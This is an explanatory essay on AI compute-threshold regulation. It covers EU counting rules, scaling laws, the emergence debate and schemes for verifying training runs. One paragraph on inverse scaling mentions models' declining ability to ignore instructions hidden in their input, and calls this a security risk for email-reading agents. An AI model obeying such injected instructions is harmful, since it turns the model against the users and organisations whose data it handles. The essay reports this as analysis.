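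Splitting up training to stay below a compute threshold is like splitting up bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold, but only when each stage of training continues from the parameters that the previous stage produced. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but ten models trained separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each are no substitute for one trained with 9 × 10^25. Because successive stages do add up, a developer could stop just below the threshold, rename the model or hand it to a subsidiary, and continue training with a fresh count. To prevent this, a law has to specify which stages belong to the same model.

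Workshop participants also discussed measuring the money or energy spent on a model instead. But developers may get discounts on computing that outsiders don't know about, and the energy needed for a given calculation depends on the chips.

### The European Commission's rules

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, this total includes activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler quoted this passage and disagreed with it.

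In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gave examples because it thought that methods were changing too fast for a complete list.

| Work | Does it count toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
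| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training separate models that score the main model's attempts | No |
| Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
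| Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission did not mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but the general rule seems to cover them too. By the same rule, a month of training that the developer threw away should not count.

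For models without systemic risk, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. The same rule applies to the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which marks a model as general-purpose. In the reinforcement learning example above, developers might count only 6 × 10^23 of the 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Developers may use either formula or another method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. The margin is generous partly because developers have to make some estimates before training ends. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold.

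The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes work that others do on the developer's behalf. Splitting the work into stages therefore does not help a developer under these rules.

Developers could still reduce their counted compute in other ways. A developer that starts from a copy of a large model's parameters has to add all the compute that went into them. If it instead trains a new model on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation, it can leave out the compute used to train the large model. The Commission also exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data before training on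 it. Competitors could then use the data too, which is probably enough to deter developers from doing this.

In the Commission's view, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. These limits are usually lower than a third of the original's actual compute, so companies have a reason to find out the actual figure.

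In the earlier example, the second company used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than a third of 8 × 10^24. It therefore becomes responsible for the modified model and has to include the original compute in its total, which puts that total above 10^25. If it had used only 2.5 × 10^24, the combined total would still have been 1.05 × 10^25, but the company would have stayed under a third and had no duties. The original developer would not have had the systemic-risk duties either, because its own total was 8 × 10^24. If four companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30 percent to the total it received, they would nearly triple the original compute.

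The Commission can deal with such cases because it treats the one-third rule as an indication, not a fixed test, and can designate a model as posing systemic risk even below the threshold. It also expected few modifications to reach a third when it wrote the rule.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but they guide the Commission's enforcement. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The counting rules appear to have stayed the same up to then. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, and its summary of the July amendments to the Act includes no change to the counting. The dispute in 2026 was about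 the 10^25 threshold itself. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

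## How closely compute tracks capability

Anderljung and colleagues were confident that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, writing that compute "empirically correlates with breadth and depth of capabilities in foundation models". They inferred that compute also correlates with the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and devoted an appendix to the evidence.

The inference from compute to capability has three steps. More training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text. A model that predicts text better gets higher average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. And a model with higher average scores is more likely to have any particular skill, including a dangerous one. The evidence is very good for the first step, decent for the second and poor for the third.

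### Compute and prediction error

The first widely used measurements appeared in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained language models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then tested each model on text it had not seen and recorded the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The lower the probability, the larger the penalty, and the average penalty is called the loss. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5 percent.

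When the model's size suited the compute budget and there was enough text, the loss followed a simple curve:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times more compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times more. But the relationship stayed regular while compute varied by a factor of about 100 million, and it showed no sign of breaking down at the top of that range, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually.

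Other design choices mattered much less. With about the same number of parameters, a model with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The models did somewhat worse on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, but improved there at roughly the same rate. These results helped the case for regulating by compute, since a single number predicted the loss well and a regulator could ignore most of the design.

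How a developer divides compute between model size and training text does matter a great deal. Compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies went on to build much larger models but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had with GPT-3.

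Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) concluded that this advice was wrong. The team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes with each. Models did badly if they were too small for their budget, because they lacked capacity, or too large, because they had seen too little text. The best model size grew at the same rate as the best amount of text, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase both about 3.2-fold.

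Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to how training runs were scheduled. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as a run nears its end, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop there. Most of their models were also much smaller, many with under 100 million parameters.

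Another of the three methods fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, some of which were implausibly narrow. This method gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute.

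Hoffmann and colleagues put their main conclusion to a more demanding test by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better in every category they tried, and it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Both models would still have fallen on the same side of a compute threshold.

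Developers sometimes train a smaller model than would be best for their training budget, because it is cheaper to run. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. One of the European Commission's examples, the model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, used 60,000. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a larger model trained on less text would have had a lower loss for the same compute, so the small model's training compute overstates its capability.

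### Prediction error and average scores

A model's loss measures how well it predicts text such as web pages. Test scores are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they rise with compute less regularly than loss falls. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU. Gopher scored 16 points higher with less than twice GPT-3's compute, and Chinchilla scored nearly 8 points higher than Gopher with no extra compute.

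Scores also can't follow the same curve as the loss, because they have a floor and a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern as roughly S-shaped. A weak model gets almost everything wrong or guesses, so a little more compute makes no visible difference. Scores then climb steeply until the test becomes too easy to show further progress. The paper cites work by David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, for both this shape and the problem it creates for forecasters. Forecasting is especially hard before the steep climb, because the low scores give little indication of when it will start.

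An average over many different tests suffers less from this problem, since some of the tests will be on the steep part at any given time. Compute is therefore a better guide to a broad average than to any single test result, but a regulator worried about biological weapons cares about one particular skill.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance at a task and larger ones did much better. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

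Versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right on two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP, about five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could also make an ability appear with less compute.

Another example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, the best language model of 2020, did no better than chance when shown one worked example, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times as much compute, so the researchers had misjudged what more compute would do for their own kind of model.

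In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy per digit, it gets 17 percent of answers right, and at 90 percent it gets 59 percent. Steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden leap when only perfect answers count. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model that is right 3 percent of the time will score zero on a 20-question test about half the time.

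Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in performance turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model rated the right option as the most likely. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the score took account of the probability the model gave to each option.

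Anderljung and colleagues did not think this settled the question, because all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as when a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. They also pointed out that forecasters don't know in advance which smooth measure will predict success. If a model multiplies when it should divide, its answer may be numerically far off even though it made only one mistake, so scoring by numerical distance would lead to a different forecast than counting mistakes.

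The first reply is convincing for cyberattacks. If an intrusion has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will break in 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will break in 82 percent of the time. The network's owner cares about the break-ins, but somebody tracking the success rate per step might have seen the danger coming. This is the useful part of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, and it gives evaluators a reason to score partial progress. If nobody has done that scoring, the argument should do little to reassure a regulator.

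Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, models gave the correct answers steadily higher probabilities while their scores were still near chance. The researchers could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists several tasks on which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including French-English translation and questions about the periodic table. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues probably explained most of the cases published by 2023, but a government can't assume that the next dangerous skill will develop gradually.

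### Abilities that get worse

More compute can even make a model worse at a task, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a contest to find examples, described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They tested the 99 submissions on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP and awarded cash prizes to 11 of them.

Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. One asks the model to complete a famous quotation with an ending other than the usual one. Larger models had memorized the quotation better and were more likely to finish it the usual way. Another tells the model that π now means 462 and asks a question that depends on the new meaning. McKenzie and colleagues identified three causes besides memorization: imitation of mistakes in the training text, an easier task that distracts the model from the real one, and misleading examples in the prompt.

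Google then tried the same tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that as the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six of the eleven tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on only four. A single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on those four. The recovery was often incomplete, though, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

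These results weaken the case for compute less than they might seem to. Most of the tasks test whether a model can depart from habitual responses, and few people would call the smaller models more capable overall. But the trends reversed in both directions, some from worse to better as models grew and others from better to worse. On a task that required ignoring instructions hidden in the input, performance at first improved with model size and then declined, which is a security problem for anyone whose AI agent reads email from strangers.

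Some flaws seem to grow with compute in newer models too. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.49 between models' training compute and the rate of certain fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.)

### Predicting capability in general but not in particular

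The 2023 case for a compute threshold depended on two claims that are in tension. Supporters had to say that compute predicts capability, but they also said that a law could not use capability directly because nobody could predict before training which capabilities a model would have. Anderljung and colleagues made both claims in the same appendix on definitions.

The claims are consistent because one is about averages and the other about individual cases. An insurer knows that 80-year-olds die at a much higher rate than 40-year-olds, but it can't name the customers who will die this year. Similarly, models trained with 10^26 FLOP may be much more likely to have dangerous skills than models trained with 10^24, even if nobody can say which skills a given model will have.

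But this defense limits what a compute threshold can do. An insurer can calculate the risk at each age from records of millions of deaths, but in 2023 nobody had a comparable record of dangerous models at each level of compute. Scaling laws could not be used to calculate the risk either, since they predict a model's loss rather than how dangerous it is. The evidence supported drawing the line somewhere above the models that had proved harmless, but it gave no reason to choose 10^26 over 3 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26.

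Either outcome of the dispute over emergence would strengthen one argument for compute thresholds and weaken another. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right that skills improve smoothly, compute is a better guide to dangerous skills, but developers could also forecast those skills, which would make a capability threshold easier to apply before training. If skills appear without warning, developers can't forecast them and compute is more attractive as a substitute, but it is also more likely to miss a dangerous model. Supporters of compute thresholds need skills to follow compute on average but be too irregular to forecast for a single model, which seems roughly true of the situation in 2023.

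### What later models show

Researchers in 2023 had to rely mainly on a few families of models, but there are now enough models to compare developers and years. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected compute estimates and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-like questions, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of release period and developer.

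Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among models from the major developers. For models from the same developer and period, ten times more compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. But after adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. With that difference in efficiency, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP could match one from the same company trained with 10^26.

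Progress shared across the field made less difference over this period than which developer trained the model. Matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times more compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got about 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Some of Microsoft's apparent advantage may arise because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times parameters times tokens, which leaves out any compute used to generate synthetic training data.

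A correlation between compute and capability can be strong overall but help little near a threshold. Models at the 95th percentile of compute in this dataset used about 1,300 times more than those at the 5th, and differences in efficiency rarely reverse a gap that wide. But models just below and just above a threshold differ in compute by far less than 41-fold, so compute is a poor guide to which is more capable. Efficiency may vary less among the largest models, which are the ones the proposed thresholds would cover.

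Mertens and colleagues do find that compute matters more for the best models. They credit compute with 77 percent of the performance of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the best model in their first period, and 88 percent of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. These figures are weaker evidence than the results for all 809 models, because each describes a single model. They also depend on a compute figure for GPT-4.5 that looks too high. Mertens and colleagues write that the top models' compute rose almost 5,000-fold. If that is the ratio between these two models, GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

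Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that researchers can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. The index uses no compute data, so it is a fair check on whether compute predicts capability. In a study of benchmark scores, Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date.

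Later models generally have both more compute and better methods, so the correlation between compute and capability across several years partly reflects the better methods. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on two benchmarks rose with compute, but that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount.

The data are also thinnest for the models a law would cover. Denain had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because he had no compute estimates for them. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, particularly recent ones. It inferred its compute estimate for Claude 3 Opus from test scores, so that estimate can't serve as evidence that compute predicts scores.

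GPT-5 is the clearest exception among leading models. Earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it was concentrating on post-training. Ho and colleagues nevertheless put GPT-5 well ahead on their capability scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The gap between the last two is about a year's progress by the leading models. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

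GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It also thought the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. So OpenAI still needed more compute to make progress. This supports the idea that powerful AI takes a lot of computing power, but a threshold that counts only the final training run would not have captured the increase.

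The relationship also changed over time. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on the capabilities index sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length were on the rise. Unless the growth of training compute also nearly doubled, each tenfold increase in compute now comes with a larger gain in capability than it did in 2023.

Evidence on how well general capability predicts a particular skill is more limited but fairly encouraging. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting events in simulated worlds, found a correlation of 0.86 between 24 models' combined forecasting scores and the capabilities index. Individual models' rankings were much less stable, and some shifted by as many as 13 places when the researchers changed the prompt.

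A general capability ranking can mislead about coding, which is closer to the skills needed for cyberattacks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. GPT-4.5 ranks slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their scale. But Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than that smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

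## Whether large training runs are hard to hide and cheap to check

A compute threshold is also useless if developers can misreport their compute without being caught. In 2023, its supporters thought this risk was small because a large training run uses so much equipment and electricity that outsiders would notice it. They also expected checking a compute figure to take much less work than testing a model.

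### The physical footprint

In an interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim roughly estimated that a run large enough to concern a regulator would take about 5,000 specialized chips for six months. By his estimates, fewer than 100 organizations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time, and probably fewer than ten data centers had enough chips to train a model like GPT-4. The chips also have to sit close together, because they exchange results constantly during training, and they get hot enough to need active cooling.

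*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A large data center can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a large supply of power. Only about 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these held AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many.

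Few companies make the chips. Heim estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that wanted to list the chips and their owners could therefore start at a few factories.

These figures are good evidence that a large data center is hard to hide, but a training run inside one is much less visible. Most AI computing goes into running finished models, a share that Amazon's cloud business put at 90 percent. Finding a data center therefore shows outsiders how large a model its operator could train, but not whether the operator is training one.

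The footprint also depends on how quickly a developer wants to finish. At 40 percent utilization, reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 8,000 H100s and 10 megawatts. Reaching 10^25, the European threshold, takes only about 800 chips and one megawatt. Commercial developers have good reason not to wait a year, since competitors would release better models in the meantime. But a developer that cared more about secrecy than speed could be much less conspicuous than the 2023 figures suggest.

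### Checking a developer's own records

Companies usually announce their largest models, so a regulator mostly has to check how much compute they used rather than search for secret projects. It can apply both counting methods and compare the results with what the company spent. A few specialists could check an announced model this way in much less time than the five months the AI Security Institute spent building a single cyber test.

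Relying on a company's own records of training compute works if the company is honest, or at least afraid of a penalty. A company that wanted to understate the compute used in a run would have to keep its false records consistent and trust everyone who had worked on the run to keep quiet. But accurate records for one model would not reveal a second model that the company never mentioned.

The US executive order of October 2023 partly dealt with this by making companies report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. The cluster rule applied to clusters in a single data center that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster with a tenth as many chips fell below that threshold but could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

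Companies may also fail to report at all. Egan and Heim cite the American rule requiring banks to report large transactions. Regulators did not enforce it from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty.

### Asking cloud companies about their customers

If a developer rents its chips, a regulator can check the developer's compute figure against the cloud company's records. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips each customer used and for how long. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' speed shows how much compute the customer could have used, at most, to train a model. In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to use this information to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify their customers.

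They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. Cloud companies would track each customer's total compute use, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before crossing it, customers would have to show who owned and ran their organizations and explain in general terms why they wanted the compute. Cloud companies would cut off customers that reached the threshold without doing so, and tell the government about any that matched a high-risk profile.

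Egan and Heim expected this to cost little, because most customers use far less compute than the threshold and the few that train leading models use about that much or more. Orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars, so customers usually have to negotiate with sales staff anyway. The banking precedent is less encouraging, since American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, by one estimate that Egan and Heim cite, though they have vastly more customers to watch.

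A customer's chip-hours can rule out a large training run more reliably than they can confirm one. A customer whose chip-hours amount to at most 10^25 FLOP can't have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on those chips. If the total is 10^26 FLOP, the customer may have trained one large model or ten small ones, or only run an existing model for its users. Even a customer that did train one large model may have used two to four times as much compute as the final run took, because development involves a lot of trial and error.

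Cloud companies usually can't see what customers are running on their computers. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Heim gave the example of Netflix, which is willing to rent computers from Amazon, even though Amazon runs a competing video service, because Amazon can't see what those computers are doing. Egan and Heim hoped that cloud companies could distinguish training from other work by the type of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are connected, which the companies already know.

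The scheme assumes that the cloud company is honest but some customers are not. A customer might split its orders among several cloud companies or order through shell companies. Cloud companies could catch some of this by comparing customer lists, but American competition law may restrict rivals from sharing them. Egan and Heim pointed to cryptographic methods that let companies find the names their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

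The scheme is weakest for developers that own their data centers, such as Google and Meta. Egan and Heim suggested that these companies could monitor their own compute use and keep records, but the regulator would then again rely on the developer's figures.

### Verification between rival governments

Governments that distrust each other can't rely on company records or on each other's cloud companies to check training runs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a system for them to use instead. It is meant to catch a government that employs skilled hackers, can tamper with its own chips, and might pay twice the cost of a training run to conceal it.

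Built-in software on each chip would interrupt the work at random, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model then in the chip's memory. The owner would store the copy, and the software would record a short digital fingerprint of it so that the owner could not later substitute a different copy. Training changes a model's parameters constantly, so each copy is evidence of which run the chip was working on and how far that run had progressed.

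The developer would keep a full record of every run at the data center, including the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of a run, repeat the training from one saved version to the next, and check that they got nearly the same result. They would do this on a small isolated cluster that both sides trusted, so the developer would not have to hand over its data or model. If the record was genuine, inspectors could use it to calculate the run's training compute and check other things, such as what data the developer used.

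To prevent secret stockpiles, an international body would register every advanced chip at the factory and track it to its owner. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make suitable chips.

With all of this in place, inspectors could conclude with high probability that nobody had carried out a forbidden run on the registered chips. They would not have to examine every chip, because a single incriminating copy is enough. Suppose the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and somebody completes a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. That takes about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,800. About 95 percent of them will have saved a copy during the month, so an inspector who picks a chip at random has a chance q of about 1 in 8,200 of finding evidence. The chance of finding nothing in n inspections is (1 − q)^n, and to reduce it to 10 percent the inspectors need

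n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 2.3 / q

or about 19,000 inspections a month. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year and arrived at about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Among ten million H100s, catching a run the size of GPT-3's would take 2.4 million inspections a year, compared with about 6,000 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because copies of a model's weights saved before its run crosses the threshold are not evidence of a violation.

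Providing inspectors would be easier than verifying training records, because nobody had a reliable way to tell a genuine record from a forged one. Shavit built on methods for proving who had trained a model, but other researchers had already found ways to defeat those methods. Repeating the same training steps also gives slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches, which a forger could exploit.

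There was also no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Shavit thought some chips would have to be exempt until someone found one. Inspectors could then draw conclusions only about the chips a country let them monitor, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to catch cheating.

The software on the chips would need protection as well. Shavit cited NVIDIA's attempt to stop people from mining Ethereum on its graphics chips as a precedent for enforcing a limit this way. Heim told Wiblin that NVIDIA knew exactly which pattern of memory use to look for, and that the limit worked for a while. Then the company accidentally released software that switched it off, hackers stole some of its source code, and users eventually got around the limit. AI training has no single pattern to look for, and a government trying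 to evade a limit would have far more resources than cryptocurrency miners.

Developers would also have to store their records until an inspection and pay for the repeated calculations. Shavit thought they would accept an extra cost of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent, but the figure depended on methods that nobody had invented. Verification between rival governments was therefore never cheap, because it would need redesigned chips, a world registry and years of research.

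### Ordinary processors, old chips and scattered hardware

All these plans assume that developers will keep training large models on specialized chips in large data centers. By early 2022, some doubted this because ordinary processors might be able to replace those chips. In some neural networks, most units stay inactive for any one input, so calculating all of them wastes computation. A training method called SLIDE used a fast search to find the units likely to be active and calculated only those. In one test, it trained a network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary 44-core processor than standard methods did on a specialized NVIDIA chip. Its developers, working with researchers from Intel, later raised this to as much as seven times. If the method had worked generally, a registry of AI chips would have missed much of the world's training capacity.

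There were good reasons to doubt that it would. SLIDE needs networks in which few units are active at once, which is not true of every design, and nobody had shown that it worked on very large clusters. Developers had not adopted it widely either, whereas they had taken up the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in almost every area of AI within three years. They have kept buying specialized chips since then. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Even if developers had switched to ordinary processors, a large cluster would still have needed a building and a lot of power, so the switch would have hurt chip registries more than the search for data centers.

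Chips already in use are a more lasting problem. By early 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features that Shavit's system requires, and governments might not be able to find them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster, but acknowledged that they limited how small a run the system could detect.

The untraced stock may now be larger than the entire stock he was worried about. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but found the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. If each run uses 10,000 chips, a million chips are enough for a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. However, Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites,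 so a government with access to sales records and intelligence should be able to find many more chips.

Strict rules might also push developers toward hardware that is harder to detect. In 2023 nearly everyone who trained large models used data-center chips with fast connections. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming chip. Some research suggested that large training runs were possible over slower connections, but would be much more expensive and take longer. Shavit replied that his system would still work if a developer divided a run among several data centers, as long as each used registered chips. If gaming chips became good enough, governments could regulate the high-speed switches that connect them or add monitoring devices to the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that training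 across many sites could make detection harder.

The extra cost was reassuring in 2023 partly because developers had no reason to pay it, but a strict rule would give them a reason. NVIDIA had already adapted to a similar rule. When the United States restricted sales to China of chips with fast connections, the company offered a version with slower connections and the same calculating speed. Heim guessed that this would make training only 10 to 30 percent less efficient. Using scattered gaming chips would reduce efficiency much more, but a developer that badly wanted to avoid attention might accept that. The threshold would still apply, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice the run.

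### Verification research since 2023

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed to do so very soon. They would need a lot of political will and some participation from the countries they were monitoring.

A month later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more cautious about the technology in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They described six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors could use the sensors to compare the work a data center's owner declares with the total its chips must have done. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, staff who agree to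 interviews, and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues thought each of the six methods could eventually work on its own. But they expected governments to be able to get around the hardware methods until researchers had solved a long list of problems, including the problem of forged training records, which Shavit had left unsolved. Many of the devices did not exist yet, or no one had seriously tried to defeat them. Whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start soonest, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

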